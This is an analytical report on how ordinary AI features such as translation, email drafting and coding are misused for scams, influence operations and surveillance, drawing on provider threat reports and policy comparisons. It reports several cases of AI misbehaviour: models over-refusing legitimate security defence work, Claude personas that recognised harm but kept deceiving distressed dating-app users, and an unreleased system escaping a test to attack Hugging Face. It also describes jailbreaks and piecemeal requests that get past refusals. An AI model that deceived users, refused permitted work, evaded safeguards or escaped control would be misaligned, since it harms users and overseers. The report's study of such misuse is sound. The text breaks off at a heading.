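# When ordinary AI features are used against victims: dual-use capability, developer responsibility and the detection of misuse

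## What it means to misuse an ordinary feature

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many kinds of task. The models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini write and translate prose, write code, look things up and summarise what they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, defines the category by this breadth, as does the EU's AI Act. The Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks.

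A capability this broad is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that writes working code for a software company can also help someone write malware. An older American usage is narrower. A 2023 executive order tied the term "dual-use foundation models" to grave dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and escape from human control, and NIST, the US standards institute, later drafted guidelines for such models. The everyday sense also covers email, translation and web design, which are not normally considered dangerous.

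### The people involved

The company that builds a model is its developer. If it also runs the service through which people use the model, it is also the provider, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. Many people use a model through a business customer, a company that pays for access and builds the model into its own product. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of an insurance company's customer-service chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the "deployer", and the insurer's customers are the users. Anthropic draws much the same distinctions in its 2026 constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave, but calls business customers "operators". The AI Act's legal definition of "deployer" excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

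The victim is not a party to these arrangements. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent email has no contract with the developer, may never have used the model, and probably doesn't know whether the sender used one.

That position seems to affect how much attention companies give to misuse. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 42% of the incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The paper's explanation is that a user or third party misused the system in most of these incidents, so the harm fell on the scam's victims and rarely reached the company. Companies that had left fraud out did add it after an incident more often than they added other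 risks (25% of such cases, against 9% overall), which the paper interprets as companies disclosing the risk once they come under pressure. The sample leaves out privately held companies, including OpenAI, and the typical case was a deepfake advertisement on Facebook, so the study is indirect evidence about chatbot developers, though the same incentive would apply to them.

### One set of requests, two customers

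A small firm that sells booking software to dental practices in several countries might ask a general-purpose model to research likely customers, write each of them a personal email, translate the emails, and build a web page where recipients can read more and leave their details. A fraudster might ask for the same four things in order to choose whom to approach, make the approach feel personal, reach recipients in their own language, and have somewhere to send those who respond. Only the firm will deliver a product, but the requests don't show this difference.

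The model works properly in both cases. *Misuse* here means roughly what it means in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on civilisational risk that treats the small case and the large one alike: the user supplies the harmful objective, and the AI changes what that user can accomplish. The paper expresses this schematically as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

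where $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the AI, $X$ is whatever outside access the assisted process has, and $C_{\text{user,eff}}$ is what the person can do with help. The gap between the first quantity and the last is the uplift. Nobody has put numbers into this function, but it does make one thing plain: the same answer gives different people different amounts of help. A translated email saves a bilingual fraudster an hour. For a fraudster who speaks one language, it opens up a country.

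*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024) lists the properties that make these tools attractive to people with bad intentions: realistic output, large volume, and an interface that requires almost no technical skill. A sales team would value the same properties. The paper's taxonomy of misuse tactics includes "scaling and amplification" and "targeting and personalisation", with translation for different audiences as an example. Out of context, these terms could also describe ordinary marketing.

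Developers know that harmless and abusive requests overlap. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), "a meaningful share" of the threat activity the company found fell in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocuous or abusive depending on context, such as translating texts, modifying code or creating a website. Hoffmann points out that a model-level guardrail against writing phishing emails will probably block some other emails as well, because the model lacks the context that would reveal malicious intent.

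### Defects, open requests and tricked safeguards

Suppose the model mistranslates the firm's price list and a dentist agrees to pay more than she intended. An AI model contributed to her loss, but the cause was a defective answer. Hoffmann classes such cases as AI failures, and Marchal and colleagues exclude them from misuse. A developer can reduce these defects by making the model translate better, but that also makes it more useful to the fraudster.

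The fraudster's case also differs from an openly harmful request. If the fraudster asks for an email that will cheat pensioners out of their savings, the purpose is clear from the request and the model can refuse. In the hacking cases it investigated, OpenAI found that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that the people behind the accounts mostly asked for innocuous-looking things that they probably then used maliciously elsewhere. Some content is harmful whoever asks for it. Sexual images of children are the clearest example, and Marchal and colleagues note that making them generally violates policy regardless of what anyone does with them afterwards. But a polite email about booking software does harm only if someone sends it as part of a fraud.

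In a "jailbreak", a user words a request to get round the model's restrictions and obtain an answer it would otherwise refuse. Hoffmann counts this as an attack on the AI system rather than misuse, but allows that attackers often do it to make misuse possible. Marchal and colleagues call both "misuse", but they separate tactics that exploit a system's capabilities from tactics that compromise the system. Of the 191 cases they collected from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024, nearly nine in ten exploited a system's capabilities. Most of the attacks on the systems themselves were research demonstrations, and only two were real-world compromises.

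That proportion supports only the narrow claim that reported misusers in that period seldom needed to jailbreak or otherwise compromise a system. The figures are more than two years old, and, as the researchers acknowledge, a jailbreak that went unnoticed would not have reached the newspapers. More importantly, their category of "exploiting capabilities" includes cloned voices, fake nudes and child abuse images, many of which would clearly break a content rule.

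Misuse of an ordinary feature is hard to distinguish from jailbreaking when someone is refused a harmful request and then asks for its parts one at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions this as one way users still sometimes obtain harmful outputs. One workable test is whether the provider would be content to give the same answer to an honest customer. A successful jailbreak fails this test because it produces an answer the provider meant to withhold. The dental firm's email passes, whoever receives it, and so do many answers that each supply only one part of a harmful request.

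### What "violates no content policy" can mean

A content policy governs what a model may produce, and the provider applies it to the text of a request or an answer. A usage policy governs what customers may do with the service, including purposes that no single request reveals. Misuse without a visible violation is harmful use in which no single request or answer breaks a content policy. People who say a scheme "violated no content policy" may be referring to any of three different situations.

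People who say an ordinary feature was misused often mean that each answer was permissible but the purpose was not. A fraudster who has an AI system write a sales email breaks the provider's usage policy, which forbids fraud, but not its content policy, which allows sales emails. If the provider learns of the purpose, perhaps from a careless remark in a chat or a bank's complaint, it can close the account for fraud even though every answer complied with the content policy.

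They may instead mean that nobody at the provider could have known. The usage policy forbids the purpose here as well, but the fraudster has either not mentioned it or claimed to be selling booking software, as the real firm would. A stricter rule would not help, because the provider already has the rule and lacks only the evidence. That evidence might be in the customer's other conversations, in somebody else's account, or outside the service, in the inbox of the person who received the email. A case can also move from this situation into the previous one when a complaint arrives.

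Sometimes, though, no rule covers the conduct. Marchal and colleagues describe activists who pressed Congress to act on gun violence in February 2024 by using AI to recreate the voices of people killed in school shootings, and TikTok creators who "gave voices" to dead or missing children. They judged such practices ethically troubling but "not necessarily violative of a model's content policies". They say something similar about political campaigns that use generated material to polish a candidate's image without disclosing it. It is debatable whether all of this counts as misuse, and some people would call the gun violence campaign legitimate advocacy. The dental firm could raise the same question without committing fraud if it sent fifty thousand emails that each led the recipient to believe a person had studied their practice.

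Blame depends on whether the provider had a rule against the use and whether it knew the user's purpose. A provider that had a rule, knew the purpose and left the account open failed to enforce its rule. If it had no sign of the purpose, it did not fail in that way, although one can still ask whether it should have looked harder. If it had no rule, the complaint is about what it chose to permit.

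### The precedent in partner abuse

Security researchers encountered this problem in another setting before chatbots were in wide use. In *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) studied how abusers use technology against their intimate partners. They held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. The participants described 27 types of attack, most of which took no special skill. The abuser might own the victim's phone, pay for the family plan, know the password from earlier in the relationship or force the victim to reveal it.

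Freed and colleagues called this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary", where UI stands for user interface. This attacker is an authenticated user with the same privileges as the regular user, and does only what the ordinary screens and menus allow. Conventional security is designed to catch people who break in or gain privileges the system never granted, and this attacker does neither. The researchers also described "dual-use applications", products with a legitimate main purpose that abusers repurpose as spyware, such as parental controls and "Find My Friends" apps. They heard 47 accounts of abusers tracking victims through location services. Spyware was confirmed in three cases, although suspicion of it was much more common.

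Freed and colleagues found reason to think that simple attacks are hard to stop. A text message from the abuser's own number may be less conspicuous to a phone company than one from a faked number, because it looks like any other text. Abusers also posted threats in terms that only the victim would understand, so neither a stranger nor a detection algorithm would recognise them as threats. The fraudster's email is similarly hard to detect, because its harm depends on facts that are not in the text.

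The study was qualitative, all of its survivors were women, and most had already left the relationship, so its counts do not show how common each kind of abuse is. Its account of how the abuse works does not depend on those counts, and it led to two proposals relevant to AI. The researchers suggested that services look for behaviour that distinguishes abusers from legitimate users. OpenAI similarly says it focuses on patterns of behaviour over isolated interactions. The researchers also called for safety reviews, in which an engineer considers a feature from an abuser's point of view before launch and looks for ways to make it less useful to abusers without making it much worse for everyone else. Their example was an app that displays the user's recent locations on its welcome page. Ordinary users hardly need this display, so the designer can remove it.

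The second proposal applies less well to general-purpose models, which have few features that mainly abusers want. A developer cannot remove translation the way a designer removes a location display. Victims also differ in their access to the technology used against them. A survivor of partner abuse often has the phone and, with help, can sometimes find the setting or app that exposes her, but the person who receives the fraudster's email has no access to the account that produced it.

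## Misuse that companies have found and reported

By October 2025, when OpenAI described a "gray zone" between innocuous and abusive requests, it had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its usage policies. One example was a scam centre, most likely in Myanmar. Its staff used ChatGPT to write material for their frauds and to organise schedules, draft internal announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage the accounts. Most of these requests could have come from a legitimate organisation, but some staff also asked what penalties people face for online scams.

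OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) followed with longer collections of cases. Much of the activity they describe could not be mistaken for ordinary work. Anthropic's report, for example, begins with hackers who directed Claude to break into networks and steal data. In other cases, though, many of the requests could have come from an honest customer.

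### Fraud with a back office

In a romance scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", operators who were very likely in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. They asked ChatGPT for advertising copy, help with their website, an analysis of their financial accounts, and translations between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A real agency with a foreign owner might need all of this. The scammers used a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist to send the men to Telegram, where staff persuaded them to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last. Once a victim had paid all he could, they blocked him.

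OpenAI doesn't say what first drew its attention to these accounts, but the operators' requests to ChatGPT left little doubt that they were running scams. They had it write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to extract in a final payment. A few users who wanted tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not check this figure.

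Another operation that OpenAI places in Cambodia, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The operators posed as law firms that could recover the losses, and charged fees in advance. Most often they asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes into "American English" or the style of a lawyer, which any small firm with foreign clients might also do. They also asked for things no honest firm would, such as fake bar association membership cards. The evidence against the firms came mostly from outside ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign of state bar licences, and the street addresses did not appear to exist. The FBI had warned of the scam, which it said targeted the elderly in particular. Shutting down individual networks has not ended these scams. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in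 August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a campaign in the Cambodian town of Poipet that combined romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams.

In both of those operations the model mostly helped staff deceive people, but Anthropic reported a case in which the model's own messages deceived them. A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run most of the profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio targeted users in the United States, who paid for more messages and matches when their quota ran out. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to gig workers, who made the video calls that Claude could not.

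An honest company could run much the same service if it told customers that the characters were artificial. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Still, Anthropic's statement that the deception and the charging were "not visible from inside any exchange" seems a little too strong. Under the same instructions, the personas could never disclose that they were automated and had to deflect requests for photos. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including in some where users had disclosed serious illness or distress. An honest companion app might also tell its characters to stay in role, but its customers would know that the characters were artificial. Clearer evidence came from developer documents, which described how the apps hid features from app-store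 reviewers.

### Marketing copy and office reports

Influence operations try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, and they need many of the same skills as marketing. An operator in Kenya asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands.

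The Kenyan operator's requests were hard to tell apart from ordinary advertising work. Agencies often ask for batches of short posts, and although the operator told Claude to make the political tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, some of the retail posts imitated ordinary users too. Anthropic found the account through a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on OpenAI's own service. The intended victims were Kenyan voters, but Anthropic found that the tweets never spread beyond a circle of fake accounts and local influencers, so it is doubtful that they misled anyone.

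Anthropic traced a much larger operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. LKM used Claude to write articles for about 70 invented local news sites, or to rewrite real journalists' work with a political slant. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Its prompts specified exact lengths, formatting, and links between articles to help the sites rank in search engines, as a legitimate publisher's prompts might. The slant appeared to depend on who was paying. Anthropic noticed that on 11 September 2025 several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The operation wronged the reporters whose stories LKM distorted and any readers who took the sites for real newsrooms, though most of the articles drew little observable engagement.

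Some of the operators' requests had no persuasive content. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The operators used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills, but also to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks, format data for worksheets and polish work reports. Anyone who runs social media accounts for a living might ask for the same help, but these work reports explained how the team planned to keep its accounts from being shut down by anticipating enforcement on platforms such as Facebook.

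A Russian operation in Latin America ran a fake research centre and seems to have used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use it to create campaign content. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that the centre recruited people in the region who apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians. Honest institutes also send reports to their head offices, so this use of ChatGPT can look legitimate.

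A routine editing request can reveal misuse to a provider. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report named the campaign's hashtags, and OpenAI's investigators found one of them in use on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, in posts that hardly anyone had viewed.

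It is hard to tell how much the models add to such campaigns, but one Russian case in the same report allows a rough comparison. A single prompt produced a batch of seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their views ranged from 57, for a tweet from an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for one from an account with more than 600,000 followers. OpenAI concludes that audience size probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, and nobody tested what a human writer would have achieved with the same accounts, but the result suggests that easily produced text is of limited use to an operation without an audience.

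### Surveillance and procurement

A consumer brand might give a model a batch of social media posts and ask for each author's likely location, age group and opinion of the brand. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was doing something similar with posts from Iran and the Persian Gulf, about 25 at a time. The operator sorted people into groups such as clerical, military and diaspora, and into supporters and opponents of the government, then had the findings written up in Arabic in the style of an official briefing. Anthropic linked the account to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, partly because the work matched a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. The project was at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that the operator had gone on to the later steps in the brochure, such as phishing, against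 real targets.

A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model as what Anthropic calls the "primary engineering workforce" for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform built for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, flags people who use encryption, and can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards.

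Parts of this resemble legitimate work. Telecoms companies need software that handles call records, and police forces in many countries intercept calls under a warrant. An engineer on either kind of project might ask a model for help with databases, interfaces and audio processing. But the consultant also had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, which is harder to explain innocently because Malian law requires a court order before certain surveillance records can be disclosed. Anthropic doesn't say whether this request exposed the account. It also doesn't connect the platform to any particular arrest, but it cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, which have documented the detention and abduction of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services.

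Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's part in the design work. The ban did not affect the platform itself, which never depended on Claude, because the intelligence service runs it on its own premises with locally installed models. A provider can stop a customer from using its model to develop a product further, but it cannot recall a version the customer has already built.

AI models may also be less likely to refuse requests to build a tool than requests to use one. In an Iranian case involving 16 accounts, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. One of the units involved claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

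A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau made even more ordinary requests. The manager asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian, and prepare tender documents, all routine purchasing work. Anthropic says that each request seemed "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings to the bureau's director that explicitly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. It is harder to say who was harmed. The likely customers were Russian government bodies and defence companies, although Anthropic could not confirm this for every order. Any victims would be several steps removed from a request for a quote on magnetometers.

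### Reports from Google and Cisco

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers the misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools. It describes threat actors increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. Anthropic found the same in most of its hacking cases. This could make some of the clues above rarer, because an offender whose software writes most of the requests has fewer occasions to mention being a scammer.

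Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of logs that offenders had left behind. It found that the models' safeguards gave little protection in most of the cases it examined. Many of those cases were plainly criminal, including one in which a user with little programming knowledge built a tool to flood websites with traffic from nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions.

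The case closest to ordinary office work was a bulk-email project. The operator asked an AI tool to build a system that would send a "Privacy Policy Update" to old email addresses, record which addresses accepted it, and compare the results of five subject lines. A marketing department might do this with its own customer list. This operator had tens of millions of records and claimed they belonged to former members of his website, but the files included records of 20 million shoppers from another company, BigBasket. Talos also found that between 2009 and 2011 the website had collected its members' address books and sent invitations to people who had never signed up. The new project did fairly little harm to each recipient, an unwanted email and a place on a list for future campaigns, but it affected a great many people.

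This case also shows uplift in unusual detail. Talos judged that the operator knew the email business well but had limited skill as a developer, and that AI significantly expanded what he could do. He often gave instructions as brief as "u do it". Some of the results were poor. An email authentication check failed throughout the period the logs cover, Gmail began limiting the messages, and the AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing faults that its own earlier changes had caused.

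These logs are useful because no AI company selected them and they cover several companies' products. But Talos could study only offenders who carelessly left logs where someone would find them. The sample probably also over-represents people who write software, since someone who only wants messages translated has little reason to install a coding tool. Cisco also sells security products, so it has some interest in the threat appearing serious.

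### Selection, missing totals and mistakes

The AI companies' reports are selective in a different way. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI described its 2025 findings on users linked to the Chinese government as a "limited snapshot". None of these reports gives the number of accounts the company investigated or the total misuse it found, so readers cannot tell from them whether romance scams are more common than fake news sites, or whether either is increasing.

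In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers were using it. If OpenAI counted both uses in the same way, scammers must have used ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month. The handful of networks in OpenAI's reports would account for only part of that use. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's ability to recognise a scam, so it would leave out any fraudster whose requests looked like a dating agency's.

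The same problem affects the clues. Nearly every case above included something that revealed the purpose: a "kill" value in a report, a briefing on evading trade controls, several news sites publishing almost the same article within three minutes. This is partly because operations without such clues are unlikely to be reported. A fraudster who asks for a translation and a web page, and never mentions fraud, goes undetected unless a victim or another company complains. We can therefore learn very little from the published cases about how often a provider has no means of knowing that its product is being misused.

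Outsiders have confirmed some of the findings. The FBI's warning supports OpenAI's account of the fake law firms, and the 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories supports Anthropic's account of S2T. Claims about impact are weaker, since they often rest on what offenders told the model, and someone writing a status report for a superior has a reason to exaggerate. In 2024, OpenAI gave a Russian operation a middling score for reach, largely because the operation appeared to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI revised its assessment after the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

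The companies also have a stake in some of the cases they report. OpenAI's June 2026 report covers a campaign against the data centres its business depends on, and a network of accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI assessed that the activity reached almost nobody. Anthropic's report has a long section on competitors' mass extraction of Claude's answers, which mainly harms Anthropic. A company may be more willing to publish a case in which it is the target than one in which it overlooked a victim's complaint, though this doesn't make the findings false.

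The reports also give no figure for honest customers banned by mistake, and at least one case shows how such a mistake might happen. A small group of accounts asked ChatGPT to draft emails from a Hong Kong consulting firm, inviting American state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice. OpenAI noted that the users wrote in the simplified Chinese characters typical of the mainland, worked mainland hours and connected through VPNs. The emails flattered the recipients, were vague about the work and suggested moving quickly to a video call. One user also wanted help installing software that can swap faces on live video. OpenAI concluded that this might be an attempt to recruit sources for a foreign intelligence service, which is a reasonable conclusion, particularly given the face-swapping. But it also said the requests sometimes resembled plausible recruitment invitations, and it could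 not establish whether anyone had sent the emails. A real consultancy with mainland staff and a pushy sales style would share several of these traits.

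## Why rules about content miss this kind of misuse

A request to a general-purpose model passes through several safeguards, each of which uses different information. Suppose a fraudster pastes an email about dental booking software into a chatbot and asks it to translate the email into Portuguese.

One safeguard is the judgement that developers train into the model, which Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) call an internal safeguard in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. The model has the conversation and any instructions from the business whose product it runs in. It usually has no information about the fraudster's other conversations, and it can't verify that the booking software exists. The email is polite and the task is routine, so the model translates it.

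External safeguards are separate programs that screen the text going into or coming out of a model. Many are classifiers, which are small models trained to recognise certain kinds of content. A stateless classifier keeps no memory of earlier conversations. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model. They block most biology research tasks and high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, and an older Claude model answers instead. They would not block a sales email in Portuguese, because it contains none of the content they screen for.

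The provider then delivers the answer and loses sight of it. The fraud takes place in a dentist's inbox.

Reviewers can later examine several requests together. Google's *Abuse monitoring* says that automated systems scan use of the Gemini API, the service through which other companies' software reaches Google's models. Staff may then examine a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". Google keeps prompts, context and answers for 55 days for this purpose. Reviewers who saw all of the fraudster's requests might notice something odd, but none of the requests would give them reason to look. If a victim takes three months to realise that she has been cheated, the records may be gone before she complains.

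### Three policies compared

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) agree on the main points, and all three forbid what the fraudster is doing, whatever weight they might carry in court.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | What the text may not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | No content for scams, phishing or other fraud; no falsified documents | No deceit, fraud, scams, spam or impersonation | No frauds, scams or other deceptive actions | Whether the sender will deliver what the message promises |
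| Surveillance | No tracking of people without their consent, and no building of tools for it | No monitoring or profiling of people's private information without their authorisation | No content that tracks or monitors people without their consent | Whether the person agreed |
| Harassment | No shaming, intimidating, bullying or harassing, alone or in a group | No threats, intimidation, harassment or defamation | No harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse or insults | Whether the recipient has asked the sender to stop, or whether an accusation is true |

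A reviewer can usually recognise an insult or a request for a fake passport from the text alone. Google's policy focuses on text more than the others do, since it defines most violations as "generating or distributing content" of some kind. That wording fits insults better than surveillance, because a list of the places a woman visited last week is the same content whether or not she agreed to share it.

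Other clauses apply only when the user has a certain purpose. Anthropic forbids compiling a dossier on someone "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", and four of Google's rules on misrepresentation end with the words "in order to deceive". A stalker could ask for much the same dossier as a landlord checking a prospective tenant.

Ownership matters most in Anthropic's rules on hacking, where six of the eight examples of forbidden conduct against computer systems depend on whether someone has authorisation, in several cases from the system's owner. This test is sensible for a company's network but works poorly for a family's phones, because the abusers whom Freed and colleagues studied sometimes owned the victim's phone and so could have authorised spyware on it themselves. Anthropic's separate rule against tracking a person without that person's consent would still forbid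 the spyware, but a request for help setting up monitoring on "my phone" doesn't show who carries the phone.

The policies differ more on government use. OpenAI forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses unless it has reviewed and approved them. Anthropic bans tracking people in law enforcement investigations but may adjust its restrictions by contract for certain government customers. Google allows exceptions where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. OpenAI's rule has a practical advantage because the company knows whom it has approved, but it still has to notice when an unapproved customer works for a police force.

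### Ordinary tasks on harmful material

Providers have room to tighten their content rules where the text itself is harmful. Chu and colleagues tested how models respond when asked to perform a harmless task on harmful text. They had an uncensored model answer harmful questions and kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, which fell into ten categories covering hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They then asked nine models to perform nine tasks on each text, which produced 12,213 responses per model, and used the same moderation tool to identify the harmful responses.

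On average, models gave harmful responses in 51.2% of translation cases, 40.0% of summarising cases and 31.9% of polishing cases. The rate fell to 7.1% when they had to write new posts on the text's topic, so they were much less careful with material the user supplied than with material they had to produce themselves. Averaged over all nine tasks, GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses 35.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 38.9%. Both have since been superseded, but newer models aren't necessarily safer on this measure, since the much older GPT-4 Turbo gave harmful responses 21.7% of the time.

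The models could often detect the harm when prompted to look for it. In a smaller test with 94 hateful texts, GPT-3.5 Turbo translated essentially all of them by default, but only 27.7% when it was prompted to do a safety check first. External filters varied in effectiveness. One version of Llama Guard, Meta's filter, stopped every harmful translation when the hateful text appeared alone. When ordinary news text surrounded it, GPT-5.2 behind the same filter produced harmful translations for 95.7% of the texts. Screening the input in smaller pieces reduced this to 17.0%. With OpenAI's moderation tool, no model exceeded 5.3%, even on the mixed text.

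Chu and colleagues treat all of this as a failure, and compare the models unfavourably with professional translators, who under their code of ethics should refuse material that could harm the public. That seems right for a bomb manual but is less clear for hate speech, which content moderators, historians and courts need to have translated. The researchers scored the responses without regard to who might want them. The user also already has the text, so summarising it adds little harm, although translating it could bring it to new readers.

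The ten categories do not include fraud or surveillance. The texts in the experiment were visibly harmful, so a more careful model or a better filter could have detected them, but it would find nothing harmful in the text of the fraudster's email.

### What stricter filters cost

A filter that looked only at content would have to block sales emails to catch the fraudster, and the dental software firm would lose its translations too. Security work already has this problem because defenders routinely handle attackers' code. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* uses its title phrase for the friction caused when guardrails meant for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. For instance, a model may refuse to untangle disguised malware for an analyst, who then has to do it by hand, possibly in the middle of an attack.

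The best-known case is from July 2026, when an intruder got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that stole credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, the company's staff submitted the attacker's commands to leading commercial models. The providers' guardrails, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work they said would usually take days.

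Accounts of the incident vary. Cisco Talos reports that a single model refused and that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face refers to several models, without naming them, and gives no figure for any delay. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

The refusal soon led to an argument about policy. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Only a month earlier, the administration had blocked distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that someone had got round the guardrails on one of them. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is open models, argued that defenders need them. The company was more moderate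 in its own disclosure, saying the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for another claim that Talos makes, that attackers work unhindered while defenders face refusals. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know what had attacked it. The intruder turned out to be an unreleased OpenAI system that had escaped from a test in which its guardrails were deliberately switched off. The case shows that a filter can hinder a defender, but no criminal had chosen an unrestricted model to carry out the attack. Talos's point that such models are freely available is better supported.

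Filters can become more precise. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If so, a large share of the earlier blocks were probably legitimate requests stopped by mistake. Under Anthropic's usage policy, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". But better filters still depend on harmful requests differing from harmless ones in their text.

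### Asking customers for their purpose

A provider could simply ask users what they are doing. The trouble is that the fraudster would give the same answer as the firm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the point precisely:

$$\frac{P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{fraud})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{honest})}$$

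If fraudsters and honest customers are equally likely to say "I sell booking software", the last fraction is 1 and the provider learns nothing from the claim. If the claim also unlocks better answers, fraudsters have an extra reason to make it, and the fraction may rise above 1. Asking still has some use, because some offenders carelessly tell the truth, like the ChatGPT users who gave their occupation as "scammer". A recorded lie might also make it easier to justify closing an account later.

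Some models seem to have learned to distrust claims of authorisation. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made while defending live systems against professional attackers in an American college competition. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them. When students stated that they were authorised, for example by saying they were on the defending team, the models refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% when they didn't.

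Those students might have been asking for riskier things, so the researchers rewrote the requests without the claim. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim had caused many of the refusals. One explanation they offer is that people attempting a jailbreak often pretend to be security researchers. The count of refusals is somewhat high because it includes vague answers, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a model has no good way to treat an unverified claim, because believing it lets anyone get help by lying, while doubting it leaves honest people worse off for explaining themselves.

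### Deciding by customer

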